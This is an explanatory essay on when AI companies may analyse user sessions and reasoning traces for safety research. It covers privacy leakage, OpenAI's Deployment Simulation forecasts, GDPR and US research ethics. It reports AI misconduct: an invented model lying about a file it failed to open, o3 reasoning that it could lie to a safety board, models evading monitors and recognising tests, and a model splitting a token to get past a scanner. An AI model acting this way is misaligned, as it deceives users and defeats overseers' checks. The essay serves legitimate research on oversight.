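# Studying misaligned AI reasoning in user sessions: ethical and legal limits

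## What a user session and its reasoning trace reveal

Companies that run AI chatbots and agents, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep records of how people use them. A session is the record of a single exchange between a user and a deployed model. It includes what the user typed, any files they attached, what the model did and what it answered. Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Researchers often call this the chain of thought. The user may see only a summary of the trace, or nothing, but the company can usually read all of it.

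Safety researchers want to read a model's reasoning trace because it can reveal misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that departs from what the user or developer intends, such as lying about work the model has not done. Users have reason to be wary of the trace because it repeats what they confided to the model and adds the model's guesses about them. Deciding when a company may analyse these records for safety research therefore involves research ethics, data protection law and communications law as well as engineering.

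### One session, from prompt to stored log

In an invented case, a hospital nurse who has lost her job pastes her dismissal letter into a chatbot. The letter names her manager and lists the shifts she supposedly missed. She attaches the ward's rota as a spreadsheet, mentions that she has epilepsy, and asks whether the dates in the letter match the rota.

Her typed words and the pasted letter form the prompt. The company's software usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it and may add earlier messages or stored notes about the user. The model then begins its reasoning trace. To read the spreadsheet, it makes a tool call, a structured request to another program, in this case one that opens files. The program returns an error. The model continues, and writes in its trace that the rota failed to open, that the user is anxious about her epilepsy, and that it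 will tell her the dates match. It then writes in its answer that the dates match.

The nurse sees only that answer, and she may drop an appeal because of it. The company's servers hold the answer along with the letter, the spreadsheet, the trace and the failed tool call, normally with an account identifier and a timestamp. How long the data stays there depends on the product and the user's privacy settings. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, found that participants often told a chatbot things they would tell no other person, and that companies keep more detailed and longer-lasting access to these histories than users do.

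### Why the trace can show what the answer hides

Nothing looks wrong in the answer the nurse received. A researcher who had only that answer would need to open the rota and compare the dates by hand to find the mistake. The tool call records an error, but the false answer that followed could still be carelessness, since models sometimes lose track of what they have read. The reasoning trace distinguishes a lie from a mistake here, because in it the model notes the failure and decides what to tell her anyway.

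Researchers have seen traces of this kind in staged tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined a version of the company's o3 model from before its safety training. In one test, the model filled in a private survey and then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Its trace included the words "they can't check. So we can lie". *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which a model was asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The model left out Einstein and justified its list by the scientists' discoveries and influence, but in its trace it attributed the omission to "a private vendetta". The system prompt in that test included a statement that the model's reasoning was private.

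A trace like the nurse's is strong evidence of deception, but a clean trace is weak evidence of honesty and may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its trace, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors under adversarial testing. OpenAI nevertheless applies misalignment monitoring to all tool-using work that Astra does for outside customers, so automated scrutiny of customers' sessions is already routine for at least one large developer.

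### Three ways a trace exposes people

A model tends to copy the facts it is working with into its reasoning trace. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) measured this with 20 made-up user profiles, each holding 26 details such as age and health conditions. The researchers asked models whether a given detail should be shared with, for example, a restaurant taking a booking, and told them to use placeholders instead of the real values in the trace. Eight open reasoning models mostly ignored this instruction, and the best of them used a placeholder in only about 5% of its traces. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one private detail. The researchers also labelled 100 leaking traces by hand, and about three quarters of the labels were for recall of a single fact, such as writing down the user's age when asked about it.

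When Green and colleagues lengthened the reasoning trace from 175 to 1,050 tokens (words or pieces of words), the share of traces using private data rose by about 12 percentage points, but the final answers revealed less private data.

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead of made-up profiles. Its 2,062 prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. Annotators had already marked potentially private details in these prompts, such as names and places. The researchers told six small open models not to disclose the marked details, then searched the output for exact matches. Leak rates ranged from about 80% to 99.6% in the traces and from 3% to 49% in the answers. The gap was widest for a version of Microsoft's Phi 4, which leaked in 99.6% of traces and 3.4% of answers,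 so checking only its answers would have missed most of the leaks.

Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) also tested closed models in *Safer Reasoning Traces*. They planted 11 kinds of details in prompts to six models, including Claude Opus and o3, and found that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average leak rate from 52.3% to 86.3%. Their prompts asked for the planted details outright, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. Their account of who might exploit a leak is more useful here, and it includes anyone who later gains access to stored traces through monitoring, debugging or review tools.

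The company already holds the prompt, so repeating its details in the trace doesn't leak them to the company. The repetition matters when the company keeps one part of a session and discards another. If it deletes the nurse's prompt and gives researchers only the trace, they still learn about the epilepsy.

The nurse wrote that she has epilepsy, and the model inferred that she was anxious about it. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies inferences that take several steps. In its example, an assistant preparing an expense report sees a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the same lunch, a contact card for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses. The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for another job, which no single source revealed. The team built 1,000 artificial cases on this pattern and ran four models on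 them with reasoning switched on. The sensitive conclusion appeared in 82.4% of traces, and in 11% of runs it appeared in the trace but not in the answer. The team designed every case to support the conclusion, so these figures show how models handle such material but not how often it turns up in real sessions.

Such guesses can also be wrong. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), users recorded why they had sent a message and how they felt about the reply, and three leading models tried to infer both from the conversation. On a scale where 5 meant a close match, the models averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. They sometimes inferred reactions that the user had never had. By contrast, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that 84% of the notes it examined from ChatGPT's memory feature rested directly on what the user had provided. About 52% of the notes held psychological information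 about the user. Memory notes are not traces, however, and a model may be more careful about a note it will store than about a passing remark in its reasoning. A researcher who reads that the nurse is anxious cannot tell from the trace alone whether she is.

The nurse's manager is a third party who may never have used the chatbot and could not have set any privacy option on it, yet the company's log now contains the manager's name and part in a dismissal. Otroshi Shahreza (2026) tested a similar situation in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*. The models played assistants at a hospital, an employer's personnel desk, a tax office, an insurer and a social service. Each system prompt contained invented records for three people and a rule that the logged-in user could receive only their own data. In all four model families that could reason before answering,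 3% to 49% of complete replies had protected details in the trace but not in the answer. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. One small model reproduced other people's records in up to 32% of its replies to questions that had nothing to do with personal data.

None of these experiments measured traces from a large provider's own customer logs, which are the records at issue. Green and colleagues tested only open models, partly because many commercial providers do not release raw traces. The direction of the results is still consistent enough that a company should expect private details in its traces, though for now only the companies could work out the actual rate.

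### Private details in ordinary chat logs

More is known about what users type. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial detector of personal details over samples from WildChat. It found such details in more than 70% of queries, even though WildChat's curators had already gone through the collection once to remove them. Personal details appeared in unexpected places, including 48% of translation requests, presumably because people translate real letters. Users pasted in private emails and messages verbatim, including what other people had written. Almost 15% of queries touched on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that a search for names and numbers would miss.

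The 70% figure needs careful interpretation because the detector counted names of organisations as well as people, and many of the people were characters in stories that users had requested. WildChat's users may also be unrepresentative, since they received free access in exchange for their data.

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure. The team collected 100,342 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had made public through share links, and judged that 8% disclosed private data in a way that created a risk. Identifiers and locations were the most common kinds, and health information accounted for about 3%. The rate in private sessions is probably higher than 8%, because people who create a public link have some reason to think the conversation is harmless, and because the team left out religion, race, political opinion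 and sexual orientation, which are hard to detect reliably. But 70% is too high as an estimate of how many queries expose a real person.

Conversations of over 15,000 characters carried a privacy risk 2.5 times as often as short ones, and in longer conversations 60% of the disclosures came in the final quarter. A model also has the most chances to misreport its work in long sessions with files and tools, so the sessions that safety researchers most want to read may well be the ones in which people have disclosed the most.

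### Software, model graders and human readers

"The company reads your chats" can mean three quite different things.

An automated classifier is a program that attaches a label or score to text. The simplest kind looks for patterns. For example, Ahrend and colleagues' rule-based version treated an @ sign as the mark of an email address. Classifiers need little enough computing power to run on everything, and they make crude mistakes. The detector in *Trust No Bot* tagged some strings as international bank account numbers, but none of them were. Most were access keys for online services, which are also worth protecting.

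A model grader is a language model that receives the session and a written question, for example whether the assistant claimed to have read a file that never opened. It could catch the nurse's case, which pattern rules would miss. Mollaeefar and colleagues tested a pipeline that combined pattern rules with a language model, and it was right 77.5% of the time when compared with the judgement of expert annotators. A grader may also create a second record of the nurse's epilepsy if it explains its verdict on her session. During development, Ahrend and colleagues noticed that their grader tended to produce wordy responses that could leak the details it was checking for, so they had to hold it to a fixed output format.

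Human review usually comes last and covers the fewest sessions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya searched a sample of live ChatGPT traffic for what they call metagaming, where a model reasons about how someone might be grading or overseeing it. After flagging and manual review, they confirmed it in only about 0.03% of the model's turns, but people had to read the flagged passages, including false alarms, to do so. Unlike someone who sees only a classifier's score, a person who reviews the nurse's session learns that she has epilepsy and has lost her job, and might even know the ward.

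### The legal vocabulary

Lawyers take most of their terms for these records from European law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, which covers more than the names and numbers that most detectors look for. They include the dismissal letter, which concerns both the nurse and her manager. They also include the model's remark about her anxiety, even if it is untrue, because opinions and guesses about a person count. That remark concerns her health, so the passage that proves the deception is also health data, which European law gives extra protection. A researcher could cut the clause about epilepsy and keep the rest, but would lose the only hint of why the model lied.

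The controller is the party that decides why and how personal data are used. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and has to follow its instructions. If the nurse used a personal account, the AI company is normally the controller, and a cloud firm that only stores its logs is a processor. If the hospital had bought the chatbot for its staff, the hospital would typically be the controller and the AI company its processor. The AI company would then have much less freedom to use the session for its own research.

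Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. The nurse shared her letter to have some dates checked, so it would be secondary use if researchers at the company opened her session months later to count how often the model pretends to have read a file. A monitor that scans each session as it runs is harder to classify. The company can present it as part of delivering a safe service, while a regulator may see a separate purpose that needs its own justification.

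## What safety research gains from real sessions

A company could look for misaligned behaviour without using its customers' records by writing its own test prompts, hiring people to attack the model, or studying conversations that people have agreed to make public. The loss of privacy from studying real sessions is justified only if they provide something these alternatives don't.

OpenAI has published the most direct test of that claim. In June 2026, its researchers described Deployment Simulation, a method that replays old conversations to predict how an unreleased model will behave. They compared the predictions with what happened after release, then repeated the exercise with public conversations, so their results measure how much private sessions contribute.

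### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT last month for the average rent in three cities, and then for the yearly totals. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) draw user messages at random from recent traffic. If they draw the request for yearly totals, they keep the conversation through that request and discard the reply the user received and everything after it. An unreleased model then writes a new reply in a setting that resembles the live product.

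An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and model graders check each reply against a fixed list of known kinds. Of the 20 categories the study tracked, 11 were kinds of prohibited content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. For these nine, the grader also read the new model's full reasoning trace.

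Researchers use the share of simulated replies that a grader flags as their forecast. If 20 in 100,000 simulated replies are flagged for lying about a tool, they predict the same rate after release. Once the model is released, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the two rates.

The simulation produces a new trace from a prompt that a real person wrote. Since models readily copy details from prompts into traces, the new trace will probably repeat that person's details. The check after release goes further, because graders read traces from customers' actual sessions.

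### Which conversations OpenAI used

The main experiments used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of three earlier models. All were opted-in sessions, meaning the user's settings allowed OpenAI to use them to improve its models, whether by choice or by default. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), links this limit to the company's privacy policy.

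Williams and colleagues left out Temporary Chats (a ChatGPT mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history), Enterprise accounts and employees' chats. They also left out traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, and from the API, through which other firms build products on the models. Their software could not handle file attachments, so they dropped every conversation that had one.

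Before the experiments, software de-identified the conversations by removing details that could help identify the people they concerned. The researchers published only overall rates. That protects users from the paper's readers, but it doesn't show what staff could see. Williams and colleagues mention that false alarms in one experiment mostly involved people casually testing the model or asking for help with school assignments, so a person or program must have examined individual conversations.

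These exclusions also limit the findings to fairly ordinary ChatGPT use. The nurse's session could not have entered the study because she attached a spreadsheet. The study also left out Codex sessions. For coding agents, OpenAI ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 sessions from its own employees.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives the forecasts for GPT-5.4 on five kinds of dishonest or evasive behaviour, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

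| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's best result is for lying about tools, a category that covers cases like the nurse's, where a model misstates what a tool returned. The rate of such lies tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

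The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall steeply, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

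To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the biggest errors remained. Because the users' requests were the same, the main problem was the artificial setting. Without that problem, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The team suspects the problem came from a difference between its replay software and the live product, and it has since fixed that difference.

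For launch decisions, OpenAI usually uses Challenging Prompts, a set of user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared it with Deployment Simulation on prohibited content, looking at rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), though 13 cases is a small sample. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where that test had recorded no failures for any model and so could not predict a direction. With small changes included, Deployment Simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

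Challenging Prompts also come from real users, so this comparison shows the advantage of a random sample over a hand-picked one, not of real sessions over invented ones. This is a mixed result for privacy, because most people in a random sample had sessions that contained no problem.

It takes much less work to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Across all 20 categories, Deployment Simulation showed no overall gain over this assumption (p = 0.66, so chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three). Its estimates were closer for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation is useful when behaviour changes a lot, and a company cannot know beforehand which behaviours will.

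The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not beat either rival method by a statistically significant margin. The final forecasts narrowly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and it says the result should not count as confirmation. Both corrections the team made after seeing the outcomes helped the rival methods.

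In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the method again and forecast that false claims of completed work would fall by about 30%. But it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

### Tests that a model can recognise

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and OpenAI noted in its work on metagaming that it has already influenced alignment test results. Real conversations might help because they don't look like tests.

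Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. For standard tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. Many of these were recognizable from obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution.py".

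That experiment measured whether a model could spot a test when asked, whereas the reasoning traces show whether it was thinking about one without being asked. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be overseeing it in 0.12% of real replies, but in 62% to 76% of replies to tests that tempt a model to scheme or cheat. This is strong evidence that such tests poorly predict how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

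The advantage may be shrinking with newer models. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers replayed 54,218 coding tasks from employees. Astra's trace showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. These figures count what a model wrote unprompted, so they can't be compared with the 5% above. The original sessions also came from a mixture of models, so some of the gap between them and Astra's replays may reflect Astra's own habits. Still, Astra seems to have noticed something odd about the replays fairly often. When the researchers excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

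### Finding failures nobody had listed

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. When the researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, the audit detected calculator hacking. The audit could therefore have warned OpenAI before release, but nobody had run it then. Catching one fairly common behaviour is also weak evidence that the audit would catch others.

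This case also doesn't show that the conversations had to be private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed conversations from the public WildChat collection with GPT-5.1, and calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in real use.

The better argument for studying private sessions is that they include what the user wrote next, which Deployment Simulation discards. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models search opted-in conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, then asked the models whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models.

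In one of them, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, with no backup. The user ran it and then reported that all their data was gone. A reviewer who saw only the request and the code might not have known that ChatGPT had guessed wrong. In another conversation, ChatGPT kept promising to deliver work that it could not do in the background, while the user waited for hours.

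Real sessions can show how users react to a failure, such as when someone runs the code and loses data, but invented prompts have no user to react. Public conversations can contain such reactions, but only if the people who share them happened to encounter the same failures. Using sessions this way is more intrusive than counting lies about tools, because software has to judge how people feel to find the failures.

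Employees can run into new failures before customers do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that works alone for long periods, which revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. For example, when a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, it split the token into two pieces and reassembled them later, writing explicitly in its trace that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these incidents.

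### Public conversations as a substitute

WildChat collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In return, users explicitly agreed that the researchers could collect their conversations and publish them in de-identified form. That agreement is much more specific than leaving a product-improvement setting on. But publishing the conversations creates its own privacy risk, because anyone can read them, including the personal details that Mireshghallah and colleagues found in them.

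Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to forecast how often certain behaviours would occur. On average, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.00014). For a behaviour that occurs 100 times in 100,000 replies, an error of 1.75 means forecasting 57 or 175, and an error of 2.44 means forecasting 41 or 244. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

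For ordinary chat, private sessions moderately improve the forecasts. This might matter to a company deciding whether to delay a release, but it is hard to call private data indispensable on this evidence, especially when the public conversations were two to three years old.

Forecasts from WildChat were far worse for agentic behaviour, where a model uses tools and carries out tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories under this heading, including lying about tools and claiming unfinished work is complete, and report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the same post's average error of 3.6 for misalignment, since six of the eight misalignment categories are the agentic ones. The two figures presumably come from different ways of averaging. It is more certain that the agentic forecasts were worse, because a separate statistical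 measure also showed them to be significantly worse.

About 67% of the WildChat conversations in the sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A collection like this is of little use for studying the nurse's problem. Private sessions are probably most valuable for agentic work, though Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat only with ChatGPT traffic, not with Codex.

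Some questions need no private data. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models they could compare, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models with invented conversations (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether both methods detect serious misalignment or just general quality, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A ranking also doesn't measure how often a failure happens.

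Anthropic also studies real use through Anthropic Insights, which shows researchers only aggregate results. However, the error figures for private data and WildChat cover only OpenAI's models. OpenAI measured them itself, on records that outsiders cannot inspect. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to run the same comparison.

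### What the reasoning trace adds

Williams and colleagues graded the WildChat replies for misalignment with and without the trace to measure what outside researchers lose by not seeing raw traces. The average error was 2.5-fold with the trace and 3.1-fold without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115).

The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll gives 3.6 and 4.0 for what looks like the same comparison. It covers five models, adding o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three, and according to a note in the post, some figures differ for this reason. Both versions suggest a small average benefit. The post also reports one large effect, for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled without the trace.

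Traces may still matter, because a test with so few categories could easily have missed a real difference. More importantly, the test measured how well graders estimate a total. A grader without the trace may mistake some lies for honest mistakes and some honest mistakes for lies, and still arrive at roughly the right number. That is good enough for a forecast, but it doesn't help decide whether the model lied to the nurse. OpenAI even defines fabricating facts as presenting information as true after indicating in the trace that it is not.

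The benefit of reading the trace is clearer in tests on individual cases. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. In tests with broken tools, GPT-5.6 Sol often recognised the failure in its trace, and sometimes planned to disclose it, but its answer could still present unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the trace missed this, so the trace alone was not enough either.

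Astra's traces are less informative than Sol's, so monitors depend more on its actions. According to OpenAI, monitors can recognise many highly destructive acts from actions alone, but deliberately poor work is hard to tell from honest failure. If traces keep becoming less informative, companies will gain less from reading them, but the traces will presumably still contain users' personal details.

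### Replaying coding sessions from employees

A coding agent's tools can edit files and send data to other systems, so running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that researchers want to predict. For the 120,000 employee sessions, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services.

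A judge then saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the stand-in had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when the stand-in had them all. The judge would choose a perfect imitation 50% of the time.

OpenAI later used this method to predict that GPT-5.6 Sol would take more seriously unwanted actions than GPT-5.5. When it monitored employees' actual use, it found an increase of similar size. In the Astra replay, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73. A company can evidently learn a lot about coding agents from its own staff's use. However, OpenAI cautions that the results reflect risks inside the company more than risks among customers, who use the models differently.

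Extending this to customers would require more data about each of them. The simulation became realistic because the researchers had the employees' code and the tools' responses as well as the conversation. To do the same for the nurse, the company would need to keep her spreadsheet.

### Failures too rare to sample

Even a very large sample can miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that none of *n* random sessions contains it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

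| How often the failure occurs | 200,000 sessions | 1.3 million sessions | 30 million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 18% | 73% | over 99% |
| 1 in 10 million | 2% | 12% | 95% |

A sample as large as OpenAI's would have an 88% chance of containing no example of a one-in-ten-million failure. On a service with 100 million sessions a day, that failure would happen about ten times daily. OpenAI says its experiments cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

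These percentages are optimistic, because a failure can be in the sample without anyone noticing. If graders catch only half of such failures, the 12% drops to about 6%. If they also wrongly flag one session in 10,000, a sample of 1.3 million produces 130 false alarms that someone has to check. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000. Replaying more old conversations may never reveal a failure that depends on a tool the old product didn't have.

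Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations where misalignment is most likely, then correcting the estimate for that bias. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a related tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out valuable data for safety tests. Researchers using such methods could closely study far fewer sessions. But software would first have to scan many more sessions to select them, so more users would come under automated scrutiny. For catastrophic failures, OpenAI still relies on adversarial tests, which can create the dangerous situation without waiting for a customer to encounter it.

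## When reading sessions counts as research

Suppose an employee of the AI company opens the nurse's session and finds that the model lied to her about the rota. He may be fixing the tool that failed to open her spreadsheet, which is part of running and securing the service. He may be checking whether the company has an incident it must report to a regulator, or collecting failures to reduce them in the next version of the product. Or he may be studying why language models deceive people, hoping to publish an answer that also holds for other companies' models. He reads the same words and learns the same things about her health in each case, but the law and research ethics treat the four purposes differently.

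Calling a study "research" gives a company privileges in Europe but mostly adds duties in the United States, so the company has a reason to claim the label in Europe and avoid it in America. Under the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), if a company is doing genuine research, its new use of the data is presumed compatible with the original one. The company may also keep the data for longer and can sometimes refuse a request to delete them. In return, it must follow ethical standards and use anonymous or pseudonymised data wherever these are good enough for the study. The American duties are chiefly ethical review and informed consent.

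Purposes also overlap and change. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation informs decisions about releasing a model and also produced a paper. The employee repairing the file tool may save the nurse's session for a colleague's study. A company therefore has to classify each use of a session rather than the session itself.

### The US definition and its gaps

The Common Rule is the main set of US federal regulations for research on people. Its current text appeared in the Federal Register as *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). UNC's glossary entry *Human Subjects Research (HSR)* defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Research involves a human subject if the investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with a living person, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable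 private information.

A study of why models lie to people about their tools would fit the first half of this definition, but a count of the same lies made only to decide whether a model is ready for release would not. Michelle Meyer explains in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* (2018) that work designed solely to measure or improve a company's own product falls outside the rule, even if it is otherwise identical to research. Publishing the results doesn't by itself make such work research, though presenting them as a contribution to an academic debate suggests a research purpose.

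It is less clear whether the nurse is a human subject. Meyer doubts that information knowingly given to a company for business purposes counts as private, since people expect the company to record it. But the definition also covers information that someone provides for a specific purpose and reasonably expects won't be made public, such as a medical record. A dismissal letter pasted in to have some dates checked seems to fit that description well.

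Under federal guidance, a company's study also has no human subjects if the researchers see only coded data and have an agreement that they will never get the key linking the codes to names. This makes sense for a table of clicks but much less for the nurse's session, because her letter could identify her even after the company has replaced her account number with a code.

The Common Rule usually doesn't cover a study that a company pays for, even if the study meets the whole definition. The rule applies when one of the federal departments and agencies that have adopted it (Meyer counts fifteen) conducts or funds the research. Almost all universities extend ethical review to their other studies as a matter of policy. An AI company that pays its own staff to read its own logs doesn't have to get ethical review unless it takes federal money or works on something covered by separate rules, such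 as a medical device.

Meyer opposes simply extending the Common Rule to companies. She argues that they would relabel their studies as quality improvement and stop publishing them, so the public would learn less about the products and about how companies study their users. This objection is serious, but it also shows that the definition of research does little to reflect users' interests, since the nurse loses no less privacy if the results stay inside the company.

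### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute over this line concerns an experiment on Facebook's News Feed, which shows each user a selection of friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, tested whether emotions spread through the feed. For one week in January 2012, they changed what 689,003 users saw. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed on a given viewing. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

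Software then counted emotional words in the users' own writing, which came to over three million posts and 122 million words. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by about 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, so the average user was hardly affected, although a small average could conceal a larger effect on a few vulnerable people.

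The researchers wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy. They also told the journal that Cornell University's review board had decided the project fell outside its programme, because Facebook had conducted the experiment "for internal purposes". Two of the three authors were at Cornell during the study. The review board thus treated the experiment as internal company work, while the journal treated it as a general finding about human psychology.

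In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that its data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. The law professor James Grimmelmann went further in *As Flies to Wanton Boys* (2014), a post on his blog, The Laboratorium. He argued that the study needed a review board's approval because university researchers were involved.

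Public anger at Facebook's mood experiment centred on the lack of consent beyond the terms of service and the lack of meaningful outside review, according to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the digital social research textbook Bit by Bit. The tiny size of the effects does not answer either complaint. The Scientific American commentary *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?* argues that people can reasonably regard bypassing their consent as a harm in itself. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (2014) found that critics questioned the unequal relationship in which a company makes people into research subjects without asking them. Felten (2015), in *Privacy and A/B Experiments*, added that an experiment can reduce privacy even when a company collects no new kinds of data. Facebook already recorded what people posted, but the experiment also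 made it possible to link their posts to a change the researchers had deliberately made.

### Meyer's defence of company experiments

Meyer defended the study in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). Companies constantly change their products without knowing how the changes will affect people. If a company gives version A to everyone, few users complain, but if it gives A to half of them and B to the rest to compare the versions, many feel like guinea pigs. Meyer calls this reaction the "A/B illusion". In her view, the untested change is often the worse choice because it exposes everyone to its risks without anyone learning from it.

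Meyer's 2018 chapter gives the example of a chief executive who wonders whether a letter about colleagues' pension savings would encourage low savers to save more. The executive could send the letter to all her employees on a hunch, or send it to a random half and find out. Her employees are subject to her guess either way. Meyer doesn't think this excuses every experiment. Random assignment is a problem if there is evidence beforehand that one version is worse for people, or if they have a right to choose between the versions outside the experiment.

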